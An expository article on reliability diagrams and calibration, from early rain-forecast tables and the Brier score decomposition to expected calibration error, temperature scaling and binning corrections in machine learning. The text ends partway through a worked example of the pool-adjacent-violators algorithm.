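# Reliability diagrams: plotting stated confidence against observed frequency

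## From rain tables to the 1977 diagram: how the plot is built and read

A reliability diagram, also called a calibration plot or calibration curve, is a graph for checking probability forecasts. The horizontal axis shows the probability a forecaster stated, and the vertical axis shows the observed frequency, which is the share of those forecasts whose event happened. If rain falls on 30% of the days the forecaster gave a 30% chance and on 80% of the days given an 80% chance, both points lie on the diagonal from the lower left corner to the upper right, and the forecaster is well calibrated. Calibration, which meteorologists call reliability, means agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

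The graph groups forecasts because a single outcome reveals very little about a forecast's accuracy. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and the day is dry, the forecast wasn't demonstrably wrong. In *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of the psychological and meteorological research, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) imagine a judge who assigns a probability of 0.7 to each of 10,000 independent statements, only 25 of which turn out to be true. The judge's probabilities are plainly wrong, but this is evident only when the statements are considered together.

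### Building the plot

The construction takes five steps.

1. Collect pairs of forecasts and outcomes. Code the outcome 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.
2. Sort the pairs into groups by stated probability. Each group is a bin.
3. For each bin, compute the mean stated probability and the observed frequency.
4. Plot one point per bin, with the mean forecast on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical, and draw the diagonal for comparison.
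5. Add a histogram of how many forecasts fell into each bin.

Lichtenstein and colleagues give the first four steps. The histogram is standard in meteorology. In *An Extension of the Reliability Diagram for 3-Category Probability Forecasts*, Wilks treats it as half of the diagram: it shows how often each forecast was made, and the curve shows how often the event followed.

When forecasters can choose from only a few probabilities, forecasts with the same value form a natural bin. Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*, allowed 14 weather forecasters in St. Louis only thirteen values for the chance of rain at a given point: 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and then tenths up to 1. When forecasters can state any number, the analyst has to choose the range each bin covers, and that choice can alter the curve.

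A small US Weather Bureau table in Brier's (1950) *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* compares 85 rain forecasts with the weather that followed. The table groups the forecasts into ranges but doesn't give the mean forecast for each, so each point has to be plotted horizontally at the midpoint of its range.

| Stated probability of rain | Plotted at | Observed frequency |
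|---|---|---|
| 0.00–0.19 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 0.20–0.39 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.40–0.59 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 0.60–0.79 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 0.80–1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The five points rise from left to right, so it rained more often when the forecast probability was higher. But the points fall further and further below the diagonal. When the forecaster put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained half the time. Using midpoints does not cause this gap, because in each of the four ranges from 0.20 upward, even the lowest probability is higher than the observed frequency. Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale.

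Brier also warned that a good match between forecast and observed probabilities does not settle how useful the forecasts are. One must know as well how often the forecaster used each category, and the most useful forecasts generally fall in the extreme ones. The table of 85 forecasts lacks exactly this information. A later Weather Bureau table supplies it. Stallard, in *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting*, reported on two years of rain forecasts at the Philadelphia office, from February 1963 to January 1965. These are the 1,462 forecasts for the period 12 to 24 hours after the weather map on which the forecaster worked:

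| Stated probability | Forecasts | Followed by rain | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 10% (mean 2%) | 781 | 22 | 3% |
| 10% | 197.5 | 20.5 | 10% |
| 20% | 157 | 30.5 | 19% |
| 30% | 67.5 | 22 | 33% |
| 40% | 49 | 18 | 37% |
| 50% | 23 | 12 | 52% |
| 60% | 61 | 37 | 61% |
| 70% | 32 | 22 | 69% |
| 80% | 35 | 28 | 80% |
| 90% | 41 | 34 | 83% |
| over 90% | 18 | 16 | 89% |

(The half forecasts arise because Stallard split the forecasts of 15% and 25% evenly between the neighboring rows.)

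For forecasts up to 80%, every point is within about three percentage points of the diagonal. The column of counts shows how much evidence is behind each point. More than half of all the forecasts are in the lowest bin, while the highest point is based on only 18 forecasts, and it stayed dry on two of those days. One more rainy day would have moved that point from 89% to 94%. Statisticians later added consistency bars to the diagram, which show how far from the diagonal a point would usually fall by chance alone.

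Without the counts, a curve can also make forecasts look worse calibrated than they were. Lichtenstein and colleagues reproduce curves from a national Weather Bureau data set of 1967–68, one for each of three forecast periods. The curves for the later periods stray visibly from the diagonal, but forecasters seldom used high probabilities for those periods, so the stray points represent few forecasts. The mean absolute error was 0.03 for the first period and only 0.05 for the third.

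### From weather tables to the plot

Forecasters were comparing stated confidence with outcomes long before the reliability diagram existed. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the Government Astronomer for Western Australia, proposed that every weather prediction carry a number for the forecaster's confidence in it. Lichtenstein and colleagues give Cooke's results for 1,951 predictions. Those with a weight of 5 ("almost certain to be verified") came true 98.5% of the time, those with a weight of 4 ("normal probability") 93.8%, and those with a weight of 3 ("doubtful") 78.7%. These results provide the observed frequencies for the vertical axis of a reliability diagram, but Cooke's weights were grades, not probabilities, so they can't supply the horizontal axis or show whether 78.7% is too high or too low for "doubtful". Meteorologists long thought Cooke was the first person to treat the uncertainty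 of forecasts explicitly, but Murphy (1998) explains in *The early history of probability forecasts* that at least part of the reasoning was older.

The missing axis, stated probability, appears in a table that Cleve Hallenbeck published in 1920. The Weather Bureau office at Roswell, New Mexico, was issuing numerical probabilities of rain for the Pecos Valley, and the table showed how well a method of this kind had performed. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2023), in *Smooth ECE*, explain that Hallenbeck pooled six months of forecasts, binned them by forecast chance of rain, such as 10% to 20%, and recorded the fraction of days in each bin that were rainy. These are the values needed to draw a reliability diagram, and Błasiok and Nakkiran trace the diagram to tables like this one.

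Brier's 1950 table has the same form. The main change over the next quarter of a century was the quantity of data. In 1965 the US weather service began including a probability of rain in its public forecasts nationwide. The review *Probability forecasting in meteorology* (1984) describes the field as unique because it had very large sets of probability forecasts that researchers had evaluated in detail.

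Psychologists were also drawing these curves. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a training experiment that Adams and Adams published in 1958. Fourteen people judged whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, stated their confidence, and looked at their own calibration curves after each of five sessions. Thirteen of the 14 were better calibrated on the last day than on the first. In 1961 Swets, Tanner and Birdsall published separate curves for four listeners who were trying to detect a signal in noise, with 1,200 trials each. Only one listener's curve came near the diagonal. In 1962 Oskamp scored clinical judges by the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers, which is now called expected calibration error in machine learning. None of the other authors whom Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed had cited the Adamses or Oskamp.

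The paper that most people cite for the diagram, *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977), did not introduce the idea. Allan Murphy, a meteorologist, and Robert Winkler, a specialist in decision analysis, published the seven-page article in a statistics journal. It describes results from operational and experimental American programs in which forecasters gave probabilities for rain and for maximum and minimum temperatures, and it concludes that weather forecasters can produce such probabilities reliably. Wilks cites it as a source for the diagram, which he considers by far the most common graphic for examining forecasts in this way.

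In an earlier study, *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World*, Murphy and Winkler (1973) asked two Denver forecasters for ranges with a 50% chance of containing the day's high or low temperature, and for wider ranges with a 75% chance. Over 132 forecasts, the narrower ranges contained the temperature 45% of the time and the wider ones 73%. Two colleagues had the harder task of assigning probabilities to ranges of fixed width, 5 and 9 degrees Fahrenheit. Lichtenstein and colleagues plotted 241 of those assessments and found that the stated probability was too high at every level. The optimistic 1977 conclusion is fair for experienced forecasters doing a familiar job, but it did not hold for every way of asking for a forecast.

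### Reading the shape

A curve entirely below the diagonal means that the forecaster's stated probabilities were too high throughout the range. Brier's 85 forecasts have this shape. Williams's 1951 set of 1,095 forecasts, made by eight Weather Bureau professionals in Salt Lake City, comes close, with stated probabilities too high over most of the range. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that forecasters may overstate the chance of rain because people more readily forgive a forecast that makes them carry an umbrella on a dry day than one that leaves them without an umbrella in the rain. A curve entirely above the diagonal means that the event happened more often than the forecaster said.

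Such a shift can come from the definition of the event rather than from the forecaster. In a year of rain forecasts from Hartford, Connecticut, it was unclear whether the forecasters meant "precipitation" to include a trace too small to measure, so the analysts plotted the same forecasts both ways. Six-hour forecasts looked too high when traces were excluded, and twelve-hour forecasts looked too low when traces were included. The other two combinations showed very good calibration.

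A curve flatter than the diagonal shows overconfidence. It crosses the diagonal somewhere in the middle, with the event happening more often than forecast on the left and less often on the right. The forecasts are too extreme in both directions. Root's 4,138 rain forecasts, published in 1962, had this pattern. A curve steeper than the diagonal shows underconfidence, since the low forecasts should have been lower and the high ones higher. Wilks found some underconfidence in temperature outlooks from the US Climate Prediction Center. When its forecasters gave a cold spell a probability of 4/9 or more, cold weather came more often than they had said, so they could have been somewhat bolder without losing skill.

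Psychologists use "overconfident" for a curve that lies below the diagonal, which can be confusing here, but they mean the same fault as forecasters do. They usually ask people to choose an answer and then state the probability that it is right, from 50% upward if there are two options. A forecaster who gives rain a 10% chance also gives a dry day a 90% chance. If it rains on 25% of such days, the point lies above the diagonal on a graph of rain and below it on a graph of the forecaster's confidence in the likelier outcome.

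The last typical shape is a horizontal line. The event is equally frequent after every forecast, so a forecast of 80% carries no more information than a forecast of 20%. The line sits at the base rate, which is how often the event happens overall (meteorologists call this climatology). Such forecasts have no resolution, which is the degree to which the observed frequencies in the different bins differ from the base rate. Falling on the diagonal does not guarantee resolution.

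### What the diagonal leaves out

The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, reflects both calibration and resolution in a single number. Lower scores are better. The modern form for yes-or-no events runs from 0 to 1. Brier added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his original score is exactly twice the modern one and runs from 0 to 2.

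In 1973 Murphy split the score into three parts that correspond to features of the diagram. Take the forecasts in bin k, all of which stated the same probability fₖ, and let oₖ be their observed frequency. Their mean squared error is

(fₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ).

The first piece is the squared vertical distance between the point and the diagonal. The second is the scatter of the individual ones and zeros around oₖ, which would remain even if the forecaster had stated oₖ exactly. Now average over all bins, weighting each by its number of forecasts nₖ out of a total of N, and write ō for the base rate. The average scatter within bins equals the total scatter, ō(1 − ō), minus the scatter between bins. The result is

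Brier score = (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

The three terms are called reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Despite its name, a larger reliability term means a less reliable forecast, and the term is zero when every point lies on the diagonal. Resolution is subtracted because it improves the score. Uncertainty depends only on the weather, so forecasters cannot change it.

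For example, two forecasters each give a chance of rain for the same 100 days, 30 of which turn out rainy. One says 30% every day, so the diagram has a single point, at 30% across and 30% up, on the diagonal. The other says 10% on 50 days, of which 5 turn out rainy, and 50% on the other 50, of which 25 turn out rainy. That gives two points, both also on the diagonal.

| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
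|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 10% or 50% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The resolution is 0.04 because each of the two bins lies 0.2 from the base rate, and 0.2 squared is 0.04. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but only one can tell a wetter day from a drier one, so a curve on the diagonal does not show that forecasts are informative. Stallard pointed out that always forecasting something near the climatological average would match the observed frequency very well but serve very little purpose.

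A forecaster can miss the diagonal everywhere and still score better than one who always says 30%. If the second forecaster sorts the days as before but says 20% and 60% where the observed frequencies are 10% and 50%, both points lie below the diagonal. The reliability term rises to 0.01 and the score to 0.18, which is still better than the constant forecast's 0.21.

In the Philadelphia table above, the uncertainty term is about 0.147, the resolution term 0.058 and the reliability term less than 0.001, for a Brier score of 0.09. Nearly all of the forecasters' gain over a constant forecast came from distinguishing days when rain was more likely from days when it was less likely. When they forecast further ahead, that ability faded much faster than their calibration did. Stallard used an older split of the score, devised by Sanders in 1958, with one penalty for lack of reliability and another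 for lack of resolution, each a percentage of the score that climatology alone would earn. Between forecasts for 6–12 hours ahead and those for 36–48 hours ahead, the average reliability penalty rose only from 1% to 4%, while the resolution penalty rose from 46% to 91%, close to that of someone who says 30% every day.

The Climate Prediction Center's seasonal outlooks for 1995–98 erred in the other direction. Wilks (2000), in *Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98*, found curves well off the diagonal, because those years were warmer and wetter than the 1961–90 baseline and the forecasters had not anticipated the shift. By a conventional skill score, the outlooks were barely better than climatology. But the temperature curves rose steadily from left to right at every lead time, so the forecasters could tell when a warm season was more likely.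 Their probabilities were in the right order but needed shifting up or down, which a user can do after seeing the diagram.

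## Machine learning adopts the diagram: confidence, accuracy and expected calibration error

Machine learning researchers who draw a reliability diagram usually cite *The Comparison and Evaluation of Forecasters*, which the statisticians Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg published in 1983. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) credits the pair with showing that any proper scoring rule divides into a calibration part and a remainder, as meteorologists had already found for the Brier score. A proper scoring rule is one that forecasters optimize on average by stating the true probabilities.

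Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, used the diagram to compare ten learning methods on eight yes-or-no problems, such as telling the letter O from the other 25 letters. They built each diagram as for rain forecasts, with ten bins each 0.1 wide. Boosted decision trees seldom gave a probability near 0 or 1, and their curves had the S shape of an underconfident forecaster. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012) tracks this distortion as it grows over 1,024 rounds of training. Naive Bayes, which treats the clues in each case as independent, had the opposite fault and pushed its predictions toward 0 and 1. The curves for the neural networks of the time lay close to the diagonal, and correcting their probabilities seemed to help on only one of the eight problems, and only a little.

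Under the same title, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2005) also presented results for seven of the methods to meteorologists, the diagram's first users, at the American Meteorological Society's annual meeting that January.

### Two diagrams with the same name

A rain forecaster states the probability of one event, whereas an image classifier spreads a total probability of 1 over many classes, as many as 1,000 in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). For each picture, Guo and colleagues kept only the largest probability, the confidence, and checked whether the class it belonged to was correct. Their diagrams plot confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy, the share of these top answers that were correct, on the vertical axis.

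Psychologists had plotted confidence in a chosen answer the same way decades earlier. Both this top-answer version and the single-event version are called "reliability diagrams", so a reader has to check which one is shown. On a yes-or-no question, the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1 in the single-event version but starts at 0.5 in the top-answer version, as it does in the psychologists' curves.

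A classifier can be calibrated for each class separately and still be overconfident in its top answers. Silva Filho and colleagues give an example with three classes and 40 cases, in which each class has a perfect diagram. In 20 of the cases the top answer has a probability of 0.6, and 12 of those answers are right, which matches the stated probability. In the other 20 the top answer has a probability of 0.4, but only 7 are right, or 35%.

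The discrepancy arises because the single-event diagram includes all 20 predictions that give the first class a probability of 0.4, while the top-answer diagram includes only the ten in which that class is the top answer. The first class is correct in 8 of the 20 cases, which is exactly 40%. It is correct in only 3 of the ten cases where it is the top answer, and in 5 of the ten where it is the runner-up to a class with 0.6.

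The top-answer version is the usual choice for classifiers with many classes because it needs only one curve. But it omits the probabilities assigned to the other classes, so a doctor cannot use it to judge whether to trust the probability of the disease a classifier ranked second.

### From the gaps to a single number

Take bin k, which holds nₖ of the N answers. Write pᵢ for the confidence of answer i, and let cᵢ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Bin accuracy and bin confidence are the averages

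accₖ = (1/nₖ) Σ cᵢ and confₖ = (1/nₖ) Σ pᵢ,

with both sums running over the answers in the bin. These are the height and the horizontal position of the bin's point. The vertical gap between the point and the diagonal is |accₖ − confₖ|, and two common summaries follow from it:

Expected calibration error (ECE) = Σ (nₖ/N) |accₖ − confₖ|

Maximum calibration error = the largest |accₖ − confₖ| in any bin.

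ECE is the average of the gaps on the diagram, with each gap weighted by the number of answers behind it. The same formulas apply to forecasts of a single event if cᵢ records whether the event happened. For the Philadelphia rain forecasts of 1963–65, ECE is about 0.01. The maximum calibration error is at least 0.07, since it rained after only 83% of the 41 forecasts that gave a 90% chance of rain. A bin with so few forecasts can determine the maximum but has little effect on the average.

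The two versions of the diagram also give different ECEs. For an invented set of 30 predictions over three classes, Silva Filho and colleagues calculate an ECE of 0.187 when the first class is treated as a single event, 0.179 as the average over the three classes, and 0.212 for the top answers. An ECE is hard to interpret unless its author says which of these it is.

Nor can a reader work out ECE from the points alone. Guo and colleagues note that their diagrams do not show how many answers each bin holds, and Xenopoulos, Rulff and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrate*, warn that two diagrams can look identical while the calibration errors differ greatly. Here are two invented models, each with 1,000 answers:

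| Bin confidence | Bin accuracy | Gap | Answers, model A | Answers, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 | 800 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 100 | 800 |

Both models have the same three points and the same maximum calibration error, 0.20. Model A's ECE is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.025. Model B's is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.165, more than six times as large, because most of its answers fall in the bin with the 0.20 gap. A histogram under each diagram would show how the answers are distributed across the bins.

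The reliability term of the Brier score uses the same gaps and weights as ECE but squares each gap, so large gaps count for more. Suppose one model is off by 0.05 in every bin, while another is perfectly calibrated on 90% of its answers and off by 0.50 on the rest. Both have an ECE of 0.05, but the squared measure is 0.0025 for the first and 0.025 for the second, ten times higher. ECE is easier to read because it is an average distance in units of probability, but it can give the same score to many small gaps and a few large ones.

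### The overconfident networks of 2017

Guo and colleagues made ECE their main measure, and much of its popularity comes from their results. They compared LeNet, a five-layer network design from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet, a design from 2016, on CIFAR-100, a standard test of classifying small color pictures into 100 classes. LeNet's points lay roughly along the diagonal. The ResNet made far fewer mistakes, but its confidence was well above its accuracy.

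| | Wrong answers | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers | 44.9% | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| ResNet, 110 layers | 27.8% | 16.53% | 1.26% |

Temperature scaling, the repair in the last column, divides all of a network's raw scores by one number, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. A temperature of 2 turns probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 into about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. The order of the classes stays the same, so the network gives the same answers and only its confidence changes. The analyst picks the temperature that gives the highest probability to the correct answers in a separate set of labeled examples. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace the idea to a calibration test that the statistician David Cox proposed in 1958.

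The problem was not confined to one network. Across most of the image and document collections that Guo and colleagues tried, ECE was between 4% and 10%. To look for causes, they varied four features of their networks:

- Depth and width. ECE rose substantially as they added layers to a ResNet or made its layers wider.
- Batch normalization, a technique that stabilizes the signals passing between layers during training. A six-layer network had worse calibration with it, although its accuracy improved slightly.
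- Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that restrains a network from fitting its training data too closely. Calibration kept improving as they strengthened the penalty, well past the setting that gave the best accuracy.

They also proposed a mechanism for this overconfidence. Training rewards a network for giving the correct class a high probability. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly, it can still improve its training score by raising its confidence. That confidence carries over to new pictures, which it classifies correctly less often. In one run, the error rate on test pictures fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities for those pictures got worse.

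Guo and colleagues wrote that they "cannot claim causality" and left open why these features harm calibration while improving accuracy. Later work supports their caution. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites a proof that logistic regression, a far simpler method, is overconfident even with few parameters and a large data set. Mattei and Loureiro point to theoretical results in which calibration does not simply worsen as a model gains parameters. Excess capacity may well have contributed to the ResNet's overconfidence, but it cannot fully explain overconfidence in general.

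### What happened with newer image models

The 2017 result suggested that networks would become less well calibrated as they grew more accurate. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tested this on 180 image models from 16 families and found no such general trend. Some of the most accurate models, including the Vision Transformer (ViT), were also among the best calibrated. Within most families the larger models had somewhat higher calibration error, but neither size nor the amount of training data could account for the differences between families. After temperature scaling, one network had an ECE of 0.0185 whether its initial training used 1.3 million images or 300 million. Minderer and colleagues suspected that architecture mattered most, because the two best-calibrated families did not use convolutions, the sliding filters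 in LeNet and ResNet.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer models with three older ones on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. ConvNeXt, one of the newer models, was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 0.094, while an older ViT was right 81.8% of the time and had an ECE of 0.038. As in 2017, the more accurate models were worse calibrated, but this time their points lay above the diagonal, which means they were underconfident. ECE alone would not have shown this reversal, because it ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy.

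Temperature scaling lowered ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the ViT, but it worked less well on corrupted images. When images are heavily corrupted, a network's accuracy falls faster than its confidence. In an underconfident model this brings the two closer together, so the newer models' ECE fell as the corruption got worse. A temperature fitted to clean images removes this underconfidence. For EVA, another of the newer models, temperature scaling raised ECE by 0.034 at the highest level of corruption.

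Six models are too few to establish a general trade-off between accuracy and calibration. There is also evidence against the suspicion about architecture. On four sets of medical images, Hekler and colleagues found the convolutional networks better calibrated than the transformers. "Modern networks are overconfident" fairly describes the networks of 2017, but a newer model's calibration has to be checked with its own reliability diagram.

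### Low error for the wrong reason

Estimates of ECE depend on the choice of bins and the sample size. Even with unlimited data, a model can have an ECE of zero and still give poor probabilities.

A model can achieve a low calibration error even if the information in its confidences is discarded. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) measured the average accuracy of a ViT trained on ImageNet on 10,000 pictures. They then used that average, about 85%, as the model's confidence in its top answer for each of 40,000 other pictures. They call this method mean replacement recalibration, and it is similar to a rain forecaster always stating the base rate.

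| | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ViT | 85.14% | 0.094 | 0.65 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14% | 0.026 | 0.57 | 0.220 |
| Mean replacement | 85.14% | 0.002 | 1.45 | 0.275 |

The trivial method's ECE is less than a tenth of that of temperature scaling. Accuracy stays the same because the method does not change the answers, but both proper scoring rules get worse. Log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, more than doubles, and the Brier score, here summed over all 1,000 classes, also worsens. A hospital that wants to send the least certain images to a physician cannot pick them out if every image has a confidence of 85%.

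Mean replacement is easy to spot on a diagram because only a single point remains. It can't be detected in a results table that lists only accuracy and ECE, and Chidambaram and Ge found that many influential papers report little else, at least in their main text. They do not dispute those papers' findings, but they worry that a subtler method could gain in the same way without anyone noticing, so they recommend always reporting a proper scoring rule alongside ECE.

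Errors can also cancel between groups of cases that receive the same confidence. Suppose a classifier gives 80% confidence to 1,000 scans from each of two hospitals, and is right on 950 scans from the first and 650 from the second. It is right on 80% of the 2,000 scans overall, so the point lies on the diagonal, but the stated confidence is 15 percentage points too low at the first hospital and 15 too high at the second. Narrower bins would not separate the two groups, because their confidences are identical.

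Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, calculate the loss from such pooling. In their example, an event has a 90% chance in one half of the population and a 10% chance in the other, and a model predicts 50% for everyone. The model is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.25. A model that predicted 90% for one half and 10% for the other would score 0.09. The difference of 0.16, which they call grouping loss, does not show up on the calibration curve.

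Recalibration cannot recover that loss, because temperature scaling and similar methods assign the same new probability to all cases that shared the old one. The model needs to use information that separates the groups. An analyst can check for the problem by drawing a separate diagram for each group, and the interactive tool of Xenopoulos and colleagues is built for this. The check covers only groups that are recorded in the data and that the analyst thinks to examine.

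## Binning and sampling noise: what distorts the diagram and how it was repaired

A reliability diagram can look different depending on where the analyst puts the edges of the bins. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) plots the same 92 rain forecasts with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins, and the three diagrams differ drastically. The forecasts gave the chance of rain a day ahead at Niamey, Niger, from July to September 2016.

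With ten bins and 92 forecasts, the average bin holds about nine days, and some hold only a few. Suppose a bin holds four days, one of them rainy. If moving the bin's edge slightly adds two more rainy days, the observed frequency jumps from 25% to 50%. Such sparse bins can cause sharp spikes in the curve, and one such spike appears in the Niamey diagrams.

Wider bins hold more cases, so their points are less noisy, but they can hide errors that cancel. Suppose a forecaster gives a 61% chance of rain and a 69% chance equally often, and it rains 55% of the time after the first forecast and 75% of the time after the second. In a bin from 60% to 70%, the mean forecast and the observed frequency are then both 65%. The bin's point lies on the diagonal, although every forecast in it is six percentage points off. Narrower bins would separate the two values, but each would hold only half as many cases.

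The best number of bins therefore grows with the number of forecasts. For m equal-mass bins and n forecasts, Dimitriadis and colleagues show that sampling noise contributes a squared error of order m/n, and pooling contributes one of order 1/m². The two balance when m is proportional to the cube root of n. The constant of proportionality depends on the data, but if it is 1, the rule gives 5 bins for 92 forecasts, 10 for 1,000 and 22 for 10,000. Always using ten bins leaves some pooling error, however many forecasts there are.

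Equal-width bins are the usual choice in machine learning, but they work poorly for image classifiers. These models give most of their answers a confidence near 1, so most answers land in the top bin and a handful determine the rest of the curve. Equal-mass bins avoid this by putting the same number of answers in each bin.

Bins with equal numbers of forecasts are still unstable when many forecasts share a value. Suppose a forecaster says 20% on 45 days, 30% on 10 days and 40% on 45 days, and the 100 forecasts are split into two bins of 50. The boundary between the bins falls in the middle of the ten 30% forecasts. If five of those ten days were rainy, the lower bin might receive all five rainy days or none of them, depending on how the data file is sorted, so its observed frequency can vary by ten percentage points. When there are only a few distinct values, plotting one point per value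 avoids this.

### Consistency bars and confidence bands

Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, introduced consistency bars, which show how much scatter around the diagonal to expect by chance, for any choice of bins. A resampling procedure of this kind runs as follows:

1. Draw a new set of forecasts, of the same size, at random and with replacement from the original forecasts.
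2. Invent an outcome for each one by letting the event happen with exactly the stated probability. A forecast of 70% gets a 1 with probability 0.7 and a 0 otherwise.
3. Bin the invented data and compute each bin's observed frequency.
4. Repeat this many times, for example 1,000.
5. For each bin, draw a bar that covers the middle 90% of the simulated frequencies.

In Philadelphia, rain followed 34 of the 41 forecasts of 90%, or 83%. If the true chance had been 90% each time, the middle 90% of simulated counts would run from 34 to 40 rainy days, so the bar would stretch from 83% to 98%. The point sits at the bottom of its bar. A calibrated forecaster would fall at least this far short about one time in nine, so the shortfall of seven percentage points may not be a sign of overconfidence.

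Confidence bands surround the estimated curve instead of the diagonal and show where the true curve could plausibly lie. Dimitriadis and colleagues produce them by simulating outcomes from the estimated frequencies rather than the stated probabilities. The bands help a reader judge how large the real deviation might be, while consistency bars show whether a deviation could be chance. A point inside its consistency bar does not prove calibration, because with few cases the bar is so long that almost any forecaster would pass.

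The usual calculations for both kinds of band assume that the cases are independent, which is doubtful for rain on successive days. A diagram with many bars will also have some points outside them by chance. Tygert (2020), in *Plots of the cumulative differences between observed and expected values*, notes that among a hundred bins with 95% intervals, about five should miss.

### Why ECE can be too low or too high

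Pooling predictions into bins makes expected calibration error too low, while sampling noise makes it too high. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved that with unlimited data, the binned error can never exceed the true error, because averaging within a bin can cancel errors but can't create them. They also showed that for any set of bins, there is a case with a binned error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49.

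They then looked for the effect in a network that classified ImageNet photographs. They recalibrated it on 20,000 photographs with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to a model's scores. They used 5,000 more to set equal-mass bins and another 25,000 to measure the error. The calibration error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice as high with more bins.

Noise also makes the measured error grow with the number of bins, so a rising error is not conclusive on its own. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes 1,000 forecasts, all close to 80%, and the analyst sorts them into ten bins of 100. The observed frequency in each bin has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, and its average distance from the diagonal is about 0.03. ECE averages these distances regardless of direction, so it is also about 0.03, although the correct value is 0. With 50 bins of 20 forecasts,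 it would be about 0.07.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias on realistic data. They took the outputs of ten trained image classifiers and fitted smooth curves to the distribution of confidences and to the relation between confidence and accuracy. They then drew artificial data sets from these curves, so they could compare each estimate with a known true error. The upward bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. This makes it harder to evaluate methods for improving calibration, because noise accounts for more of the remaining ECE as calibration improves.

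A perfectly calibrated network tested on 10,000 pictures with 15 bins could have an ECE of about 1% from noise alone. In 2017, Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.53% for their ResNet, far above that level, so the overconfidence was real. Temperature scaling reduced it to 1.26%, which is barely above the noise level, and ranking repair methods by differences of that size would mean little.

Roelofs and colleagues recommend equal-mass bins, which gave less bias than equal-width bins for every binned estimator they tried, together with one of two corrections. The first comes from meteorology, where Bröcker and, separately, Ferro and Fricker published it in 2012. It subtracts from each squared gap the amount that noise should have added:

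Debiased squared error = Σ (nₖ/N) [(accₖ − confₖ)² − accₖ(1 − accₖ)/(nₖ − 1)].

In the example with 100 forecasts per bin, noise adds 0.0016 to the squared gap on average, and the correction subtracts about the same amount. Kumar and colleagues proved that the number of cases required grows with the square root of the number of bins for this estimator, and in proportion to the number of bins for the uncorrected one. The formula applies to squared gaps. For ECE, which uses absolute gaps, they offer a correction that worked well in experiments but has no comparable proof.

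The second correction, the monotonic sweep, sets the number of bins. The analyst starts with two equal-mass bins and adds one at a time as long as the observed frequencies never fall from one bin to the next, then uses the last number that passes. In the simulations, the debiased estimator was better for perfectly calibrated models and the sweep was better for models with realistic errors. When Roelofs and colleagues used each measure to pick the best of three recalibration methods for each of the ten networks, they chose correctly seven times with the sweep and three times with the standard ECE.

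Corrections can't make up for a lack of data. In a simulation with a 5% false alarm rate, detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 cases. With fewer than 500 cases, neither the sweep nor the standard ECE reliably detected an error of 10% or less.

### Letting the data choose the bins

Dimitriadis and colleagues removed the need to choose bins. Their CORP diagram uses isotonic regression to plot the best-fitting curve that never decreases. The pool-adjacent-violators (PAV) algorithm computes this curve by sorting the cases by forecast and starting with one group for each distinct forecast value. Wherever a group has a lower observed frequency than the group before it, the algorithm merges the two and calculates their combined frequency. It repeats this until no such pair remains.

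Here is an invented set of eight forecasts:

| Forecast | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
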